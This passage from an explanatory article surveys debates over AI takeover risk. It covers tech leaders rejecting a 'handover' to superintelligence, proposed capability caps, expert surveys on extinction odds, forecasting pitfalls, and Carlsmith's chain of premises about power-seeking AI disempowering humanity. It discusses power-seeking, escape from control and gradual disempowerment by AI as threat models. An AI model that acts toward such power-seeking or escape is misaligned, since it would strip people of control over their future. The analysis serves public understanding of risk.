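Teslo found that many people shared his view, and that some welcomed it. Parekh reports Teslo's estimate that 30–40% of the AI safety community outside the big companies holds some version of it, along with a larger share of people in core roles inside those companies. The estimate is an impression from conversations, not the result of a survey. Teslo objects that nobody has explained how we could establish that an AI is benevolent, or when the rest of humanity would get to consent. She adds that being close to a technology doesn't make people good at predicting what it will do to society.

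In his own essay, published on November 22, Alexandr Wang wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI" and called for technology that gives all humans more power over their lives, according to TheWrap. He thinks this is possible, but probably only if the whole industry leaves what he calls the default path. In a post the next day, which appears in ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026), he added that "this path is not inevitable" and that leaders matter more than ever.

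Wang leads Meta Superintelligence Labs, which is trying to build the systems he is worried about. The Free Press Journal's *'Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI'* notes that his essay leaves it unclear whether Meta's approach is part of the default path. Common Dreams reports that Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, told his followers he agreed with the thrust of the essay, but said Wang had not written that Meta would slow down or that the government should make it do so. Wang did mention Meta's delayed model, and said that Zuckerberg wants developers to spend most of their computing power on serving customers instead of on recursive self-improvement.

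Wang's reasoning also has a gap. He finds it hard to imagine people staying in control of a superintelligence 1,000 times as capable as they are in every field. If he is right, anyone who rejects a handover should also refuse to build such a system, but he says that superintelligence is arriving. His two positions are consistent only if people can stop short of that level, and he doesn't say where or how they would stop.

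Three days later, according to Yeni Şafak's *Tech leaders push back on Anthropic view of handing power to AI*, Axios reported that some Anthropic employees close to Dario Amodei think humans will and should hand over some authority to superintelligent AI. The company disputed this. Amodei said it was absurd to claim that he wanted people to surrender their free will. He said the old argument against autocracy, that people should not trade self-government for efficiency, "applies word for word against governance by AI". NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'* quotes his reply at length.

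Garrison Lovely's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, published in Obsolete, quotes an internal Anthropic slide, several years old, in which co-founder Jared Kaplan described a better world as a "utopia ruled by god in a box". Lovely asks whether Kaplan and Amodei now disavow it. He accepts that machines might do some jobs better than people, but he thinks individuals handing over particular decisions is very different from a few technologists making that choice for everyone, permanently. He also doubts that any public would vote to build a technology designed to replace its labor.

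In his defense, Amodei mainly argued that his critics had confused AI that performs tasks with AI that governs. He counts driving cars, designing drugs and writing software as tasks, and he wants people to keep making political decisions. According to CIOL's *Dario Amodei Defends Human Control Over AI, Rejects Surrendering Decision-Making to Machines*, he also accused rivals of talking about human agency for commercial and political advantage while selling ever more automation.

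The distinction answers the charge that he wants an AI ruler, but not Kulveit and colleagues' argument that people lose power by letting AI take over ordinary tasks. The citizens in the example never let an AI govern them, but once it did their jobs, their government no longer needed them. Amodei partly recognizes this, since he suggests slowing or pausing some automation to give workers time to adapt.

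On November 30, OpenAI went further than Wang had and proposed limits on how far superintelligence may exceed people, arguing that people could be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it were vastly beyond their understanding. The limits could rise as safety methods improved. OpenAI suggested measuring capability by *perplexity*, which reflects how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests. In *People must remain in control of the future*, the company also promises that it would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control over its future. But the plan depends on shared standards that OpenAI's rivals haven't accepted.

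In Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*, Altman says he strongly disagrees with a gradual handover, and that preventing one requires dealing with competitive pressure and with both accidental and intentional transfers of control. A cap on intelligence would help mainly with intentional transfers, by ruling out the godlike AI that Alexander imagines asking to arrange the world. It would do much less to prevent accidental ones, because AI only as capable as a good accountant, soldier or civil servant, but much cheaper, would be enough to move a country from the first column of the table to the last.

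## Whether to expect a good, a neutral or a bad outcome

Someone who is sure that people will lose control of AI can still be unsure whether the result will be good or bad. Nobody can measure this in advance, so most numerical estimates come from asking experts. Since 2016, AI Impacts has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. In one question, respondents assume that machines will someday do every task better and more cheaply than people, then divide 100% probability among five possible long-run effects on humanity, from extremely good (such as rapid growth in human flourishing) to extremely bad (such as human extinction).

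### What AI researchers expect

Here are results from two rounds of the survey, from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) and AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?*:

| Long-run effect | 2016, median answer | 2022, average answer |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely good | 20% | 24% |
| On balance good | 25% | 26% |
| More or less neutral | 20% | 18% |
| On balance bad | 10% | 17% |
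| Extremely bad | 5% | 14% |

The columns can't be compared to find a trend, because one gives medians and the other averages. (The medians add up to only 80% because the researcher in the middle on one outcome may not be in the middle on another.) AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022) reports a median of 5% for an extremely bad outcome in both surveys. But the share of researchers who thought such an outcome at least 50% likely rose from 3% to 9%, which raises the average without moving the median.

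In the 2023 round, 2,778 researchers responded, about 15% of those invited. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that 68% thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones. Nearly half of this group still gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. Across all respondents, the median probability given to an extremely bad outcome was 5% and the mean was 9%.

AI Impacts also asks researchers how likely AI is to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. The median answer rose from 5% in 2023 to 10% in December 2024, and the mean rose from 16.2% to 18.3%. AI Impacts did not publish the December 2024 results until September 2026, in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The newest large survey of AI researchers is therefore two years old, and none of its respondents had seen the time-horizon chart or heard of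 the Hugging Face intrusion when they answered.

Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) explains who the respondents were. AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations and got 2,052 replies, of which it analyzed 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. If the roughly 90% who did not reply would have given 5% on average, the mean for everyone invited would be about 6% instead of 18%. AI Impacts checked for response bias in 2023 and found that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates, but worried people may still have been more willing to answer. Staff at frontier developers are probably underrepresented, because their companies now publish less at the conferences from which AI Impacts draws its sample.

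In a newer, much smaller poll, the news site Cybernews questioned 103 AI researchers in October 2026, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. About 49% expected a good long-run effect and 29% a bad one. The researchers' averages in 2022 were 50% and 31%, so the summer's frightening news doesn't seem to have changed the balance much. However, a sample this small could easily be off by ten points.

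### What forecasters expect

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for AI experts and *superforecasters*, people with excellent records at predicting events a year or two ahead. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. For the chance that AI would kill at least a tenth of humanity within a span of a few years, the medians were 12% and about 2%. The two groups spent months exchanging arguments and hardly changed each other's minds.

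Expecting slower progress no longer seems to be why superforecasters worry less. In the spring of 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked when an AI model would complete eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives the median answers as 2028 for superforecasters, 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public.

### Three meanings of "expected"

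Suppose there is a 45% chance of a good outcome worth +100, a 45% chance of a bad one worth −100, and a 10% chance of a neutral one worth 0. What should we expect?

- The *average* is 0.45 × 100 − 0.45 × 100 + 0.10 × 0 = 0, the same as the neutral outcome. Economists call this the expected value.
- The *middle* outcome is also neutral, since 45% of the probability lies on either side of it.
- The *most likely* outcome is good or bad, which tie at 45%. A neutral outcome is the least likely of the three.

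Someone who expects AI to make no difference on average may still believe that it will almost certainly make an enormous difference, good or bad. That is a reason to find out which it will be and to try to influence it.

The average can also be negative when a good outcome is more likely than a bad one. Take the 2022 answers and value the first four outcomes at +100, +50, 0 and −50. The researchers gave good outcomes 50% and bad ones 31%, but the average depends heavily on how bad "extremely bad" is:

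| Value of an extremely bad outcome | Average value |
|---|---|
| −100 | +14.5 |
| −200 | +0.5 |
| −1,000 | −111.5 |

If extinction is more than about twice as bad as the best outcome is good, the average value of these optimistic-looking answers is negative. Valuing the best outcome at +1,000 as well makes the average positive again, at about +105. The most extreme outcomes determine whether the average is positive or negative, even though together they get only 38% of the probability.

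A permanent loss can easily dominate an average, even if it is unlikely. A loss of ten points a year totals 200 points if people reverse it after 20 years, but 10,000 points over 1,000 years if they never do. Over that period, a 2% chance of the permanent loss is therefore as bad, on average, as a certain temporary loss.

### Better or worse than what?

None of the five answers in the AI Impacts question includes a baseline for comparison. Suppose today's world is worth 50 points and developers hurry to build AGI, which leads to a world worth 70. If they had waited ten years and made it safer, the world would have been worth 85. The best world that people could have reached is worth 1,000.

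The hurried world is 20 points better than today's but 15 points worse than the one where developers waited, and it achieves only 7% of what was possible. Two researchers could agree about every detail of this future, and one could call it good and the other bad, depending on what they compare it with. "Neutral" is just as ambiguous, because a world twice as rich as today's might be no richer than it would have been without AI.

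People tend to judge outcomes against the baseline that suits their argument. The founders of Mechanize compare full automation with the present, in which people die of diseases that AI might cure. Supporters of a pause compare a hurried future with a careful one. In *Better Futures*, a 2025 essay series from the research organization Forethought, William MacAskill compares possible futures with the best one people could achieve. He argues that avoiding extinction may be a smaller part of the problem than making the future good.

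In his illustration, humanity has an 80% chance of surviving, and a surviving civilization would achieve 10% of the best possible value. The expected loss from extinction is then 0.2 × 10%, or 2% of the best possible value, because humanity would have achieved only 10% anyway. The expected loss from surviving but falling short of the best future is 0.8 × 90%, or 72%, which is 36 times as much.

The factor of 36 comes mostly from assuming that a surviving civilization would achieve 10% of the best possible value. If it achieved half, the two losses would be 10% and 40%, a factor of four. MacAskill also compares only the size of the problems, not how easily people could reduce them. It may be much easier to agree on preventing extinction than on what the best future would be. But he has found a gap in the surveys, since researchers could expect a good outcome compared with today and still think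 people will waste most of their opportunities.

### Why estimates run from under 1% to over 90%

Estimates of the chance of disaster often appear side by side as if they were answers to one question. They usually aren't:

| Who | Outcome | Period | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction | By 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts, 2022 | Extinction | By 2100 | 3% |
| AI researchers, 2024 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | No limit | 10% |
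| Geoffrey Hinton | Death of all humans | A decade | 10% |
| Evan Hubinger | Extinction | A decade | Over 10% |
| Geoffrey Irving | Extinction | None stated | About 50% |
| Marcus Williams | Extinction, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown | Three years | 70% |
| MIRI's leaders | Extinction, without an aggressive government response | No limit | Over 90% |

IBTimes Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* reports that Hinton, a Nobel Prize-winning pioneer of neural networks, gave his estimate to the BBC. He added, "Nobody knows how to estimate it". *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) gives the figures for Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic; Irving, who used to work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind; and Williams, of OpenAI.

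Hinton's 10% equals the researchers' median but covers only ten years. If the risk stayed at 10% in every decade until 2100, the total would be about 54%. It probably wouldn't stay constant, since people might solve the problem or lose their chance to. Even so, Hinton is clearly more worried than a researcher who gives 10% for all time.

The estimates also differ in which outcomes they count. A permanent loss of control that killed nobody would count in the AI Impacts survey but not in the 2022 tournament. The last two estimates in the table are default forecasts, because they assume that governments don't take the actions their authors recommend.

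Some people also give low estimates because they doubt that AI will ever become very capable. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, a reader commenting on Hanania makes this point about optimistic forecasts. Suppose someone gives a 50% chance that AI never surpasses people, a 40% chance that it does and all goes well, and a 10% chance that it kills everyone. If AI does surpass people, the risk of extinction is 0.10 / 0.50, or 20%. This person should then become twice as worried, without changing their mind about how dangerous such AI is.

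Even people who answer the same question about the same period can give very different estimates, because the answer depends on several probabilities multiplied together. If disaster requires six things, someone who gives each a 45% chance gets 0.45⁶, or 0.8%, while someone who gives each a 99% chance gets 94%. The leaders of MIRI give estimates near the top of the range because they think nearly every step follows from building superintelligence with current methods.

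### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-known calculation of this kind comes from Joe Carlsmith's 2021 report, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* He estimated the chance that AI systems seeking power would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070, meaning one that destroys most of humanity's long-term potential. Each probability assumes that the premises above it are true:

| Premise | Probability | Running product |
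|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build powerful AI that makes plans and understands the world strategically | 65% | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that don't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that do but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use seek power in ways that do enormous damage | 65% | 14% |
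| This continues until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith's argument covers all four claims about AI, from whether anyone will build it to whether a permanent loss of control would be bad. He is nearly certain that such a loss would be bad. He is most doubtful that safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones, and that a failure would grow into the permanent disempowerment of humanity.

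The result is very sensitive to small changes in the probabilities. Adding ten percentage points to each of the first five raises it to 12%, and subtracting ten from each lowers it to 1.8%. Few people could say with confidence whether they give one of these premises a 40% or a 50% chance of being true.

In 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. Faster AI progress alone can't explain that. Even if he had become certain that people could build such systems and would want to, making the first two probabilities 100%, the product would be only 9.9%, so he must also have become more pessimistic about at least one later step. But progress since 2021 could almost double the estimated risk for someone who kept his other numbers.

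Yudkowsky and others object that breaking a prediction into many stages makes it look less likely than it is. People hesitate to give any stage a probability as high as 98%, and multiplying six moderate probabilities gives a small number. People also forget that each stage's probability should assume the earlier stages have already happened.

Suppose alignment is equally likely to be hard or easy. If it is hard, developers have a 70% chance of failing to align their systems and a 70% chance of failing to contain them. If it is easy, both chances are 10%. The probability of both failures is then (0.7² + 0.1²) / 2, or 25%. Each failure has an average probability of 40%, but multiplying 0.4 by 0.4 gives only 16%. That is too low because a failure to align is evidence that alignment is hard, which makes a failure to contain more likely.

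Carlsmith's formula is valid because each probability is conditional on the earlier premises being true. The objection is that people are bad at imagining those premises are true when they choose the numbers. His chain of premises also leaves out other routes to disaster, such as a dictator with an obedient AI.

Others think that long chains of conditions should make us less worried. *Red teaming existential risk from AI* criticizes doomsday scenarios for piling up assumptions, for example that superintelligence is possible, that it escapes control and that it decides to destroy humanity. This is a fair criticism of a detailed story that gives no probabilities. But a long list of conditions doesn't make an outcome unlikely if each condition makes the next one probable. A flight to Paris depends on the engines, wings, pilots and runway all being in order, but it will still probably get there.

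### How the question and the sample change the answer

AI Impacts asked some researchers a narrower version of its extinction question, which covered only disasters caused by people's inability to control AI. Such a disaster can't be more likely than an AI disaster of any kind, yet in 2023 the median answer was 10% for the narrower question and 5% for the general one. This could be because different people answered each version, or because naming a cause makes a disaster easier to imagine.

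AI Impacts' *FAQ* argues that the results are robust because four different questions about outcomes like extinction all produced medians of 5% or 10%. This is good evidence that most researchers don't consider the risk negligible, but they may also have chosen a small round number because they didn't know what else to say.

Wording affects the dates even more. In the 2024 round, the researchers gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When AI Impacts asked when people could automate every occupation, the date for a 50% chance was 2098. An occupation consists of tasks, so the two answers can't both be right.

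Wording can also mislead readers of the results. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel what share of its members would say in 2030 that AI progress had most closely matched a "rapid" scenario. Its report first presented the average answer, 23%, as the probability of rapid progress. But someone could be certain that progress won't be rapid and still expect 23% of the panel to say that it was. After critics objected, the institute restored the original wording, according to a comment on *Introducing LEAP the longitudinal expert AI panel*.

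Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticizes AI Impacts for asking about extinction at all. Portfolio reports that only 3% of more than 4,000 AI researchers named existential risk as their main concern when a different survey let them answer in their own words. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* says that their worries were more immediate and social. Researchers can have other main concerns and still give extinction some probability when asked about it. Most drivers, for example, worry more about traffic than about dying in a crash, but they wear seat belts and would give a fatal crash some probability if asked.

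Survey answers depend at least as much on who is asked as on how the question is worded. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey that put an almost identical question about extinction to the audience of a Harvard event on AI risk. Before the event, their average answer was 50.5%, about three times that of the AI researchers in 2023. People who attend an event about AI risk are probably more worried than most.

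Surveys of ordinary optimism about AI also produce different results. In 2025 the Pew Research Center found that 56% of American AI experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026) found that only 33% of people who work with the technology and 10% of the public viewed AI's long-term impact favorably. Experts were more hopeful than the public in both surveys, but whether most experts are hopeful depends on which ones are surveyed.

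AI models' estimates of extinction risk from AI vary much less than human researchers' estimates. For *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 models AI Impacts' extinction question. The median was 10%, and the middle 90% of the models' estimates ran from 3.5% to 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% for the human researchers. More expensive models tended to give higher estimates. But 18% of the models' explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters, so the models may largely have repeated what people had published. Treating them as 241 more experts would count the same opinions many times.

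### Forecasters' track record

Nobody has a track record of predicting human extinction. A forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain on 100 days can check whether it rained on about 70 of them, but extinction can happen only once, and nobody would be left to check the forecast. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) makes the same point about AGI, which experts understand better than most people but have never been able to forecast repeatedly.

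Forecasters have often underestimated AI on smaller questions, where their predictions can be tested. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave it 8.6%. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. In the institute's spring 2026 survey, the median expert, superforecaster and member of the public all expected the longest 80% time horizon to reach three to four hours by December. METR reported that Claude Mythos Preview was already at about that level before the survey closed.

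AI researchers have also kept moving their forecasts earlier. In 2016 they gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2061. That date moved to 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024.

These mistakes don't show that people also underestimate the danger, since someone can be wrong about how fast AI will improve but still right that people will handle it well. But faster progress leaves less time for safety research, so anyone whose low estimate of the danger relied on having decades to prepare should raise it.

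In November 2026, several prominent people in AI safety became much more alarmed. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, who sees "a reasonable chance" of a disaster within six months that kills very large numbers of people or overthrows the government. The magazine says most people in that community expect such risks to be a few years away and don't consider them inevitable. A forecast for the next six months is much easier to check than one for 2100, but "a reasonable chance" could mean 5% or 40%, so if nothing happens by May, we won't learn much about whether he was right.

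### What forecasts assume about people's choices

Some decisions don't require a precise estimate of the risk. Even if the risk is 0.38%, as the superforecasters estimate, a safety program that cut it by a tenth would save about three million lives in expectation, so both the superforecasters and the more worried AI researchers should want to fund it.

But a decision to stop AI development could depend on which number is right. Suppose a ten-year halt would remove the risk entirely, but 50 million people would die because cures arrived later. Counting only people alive today, the risk amounts to 800 million expected deaths at the researchers' 10%, which would easily justify the halt, but about 30 million at 0.38%, which would not.

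A low estimate is also a poor argument against regulation if it already assumes that governments will restrict dangerous AI. Another reader of Hanania's newsletter suspects that some optimistic forecasters assume this. For example, an expert might put the risk at 40% without new rules and 2% with them, and be 90% sure that governments will adopt them. Her unconditional forecast is then 0.1 × 40% + 0.9 × 2%, or about 6%. If governments decide against the rules because that forecast is low, the risk is 40% by her own estimate.

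Surveys can avoid this problem by asking for separate forecasts. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) did this in late 2025, asking 272 experts how likely each of 24 kinds of risk was to cause a catastrophe by 2030, such as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. The experts gave 18 of the risks more than a 10% chance of doing so if people carried on as usual, but only five if people took practical precautions.

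That is evidence that experts don't consider the outcome fixed, but it is weaker than it looks. A fall in risk from 11% to 9% would count as an improvement, and a $100 billion loss, less than the damage from Hurricane Katrina, is far from extinction. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* also reports that all 24 risks stayed above 5% even with precautions.

In its 2024 survey, AI Impacts also asked researchers which global pace of AI development over the next five years would make them most optimistic. According to Portfolio, 34% chose a faster pace, 34% a slower one and 29% the current one. About two-thirds therefore think a change of speed would improve humanity's prospects, but they are evenly split on whether to speed up or slow down.
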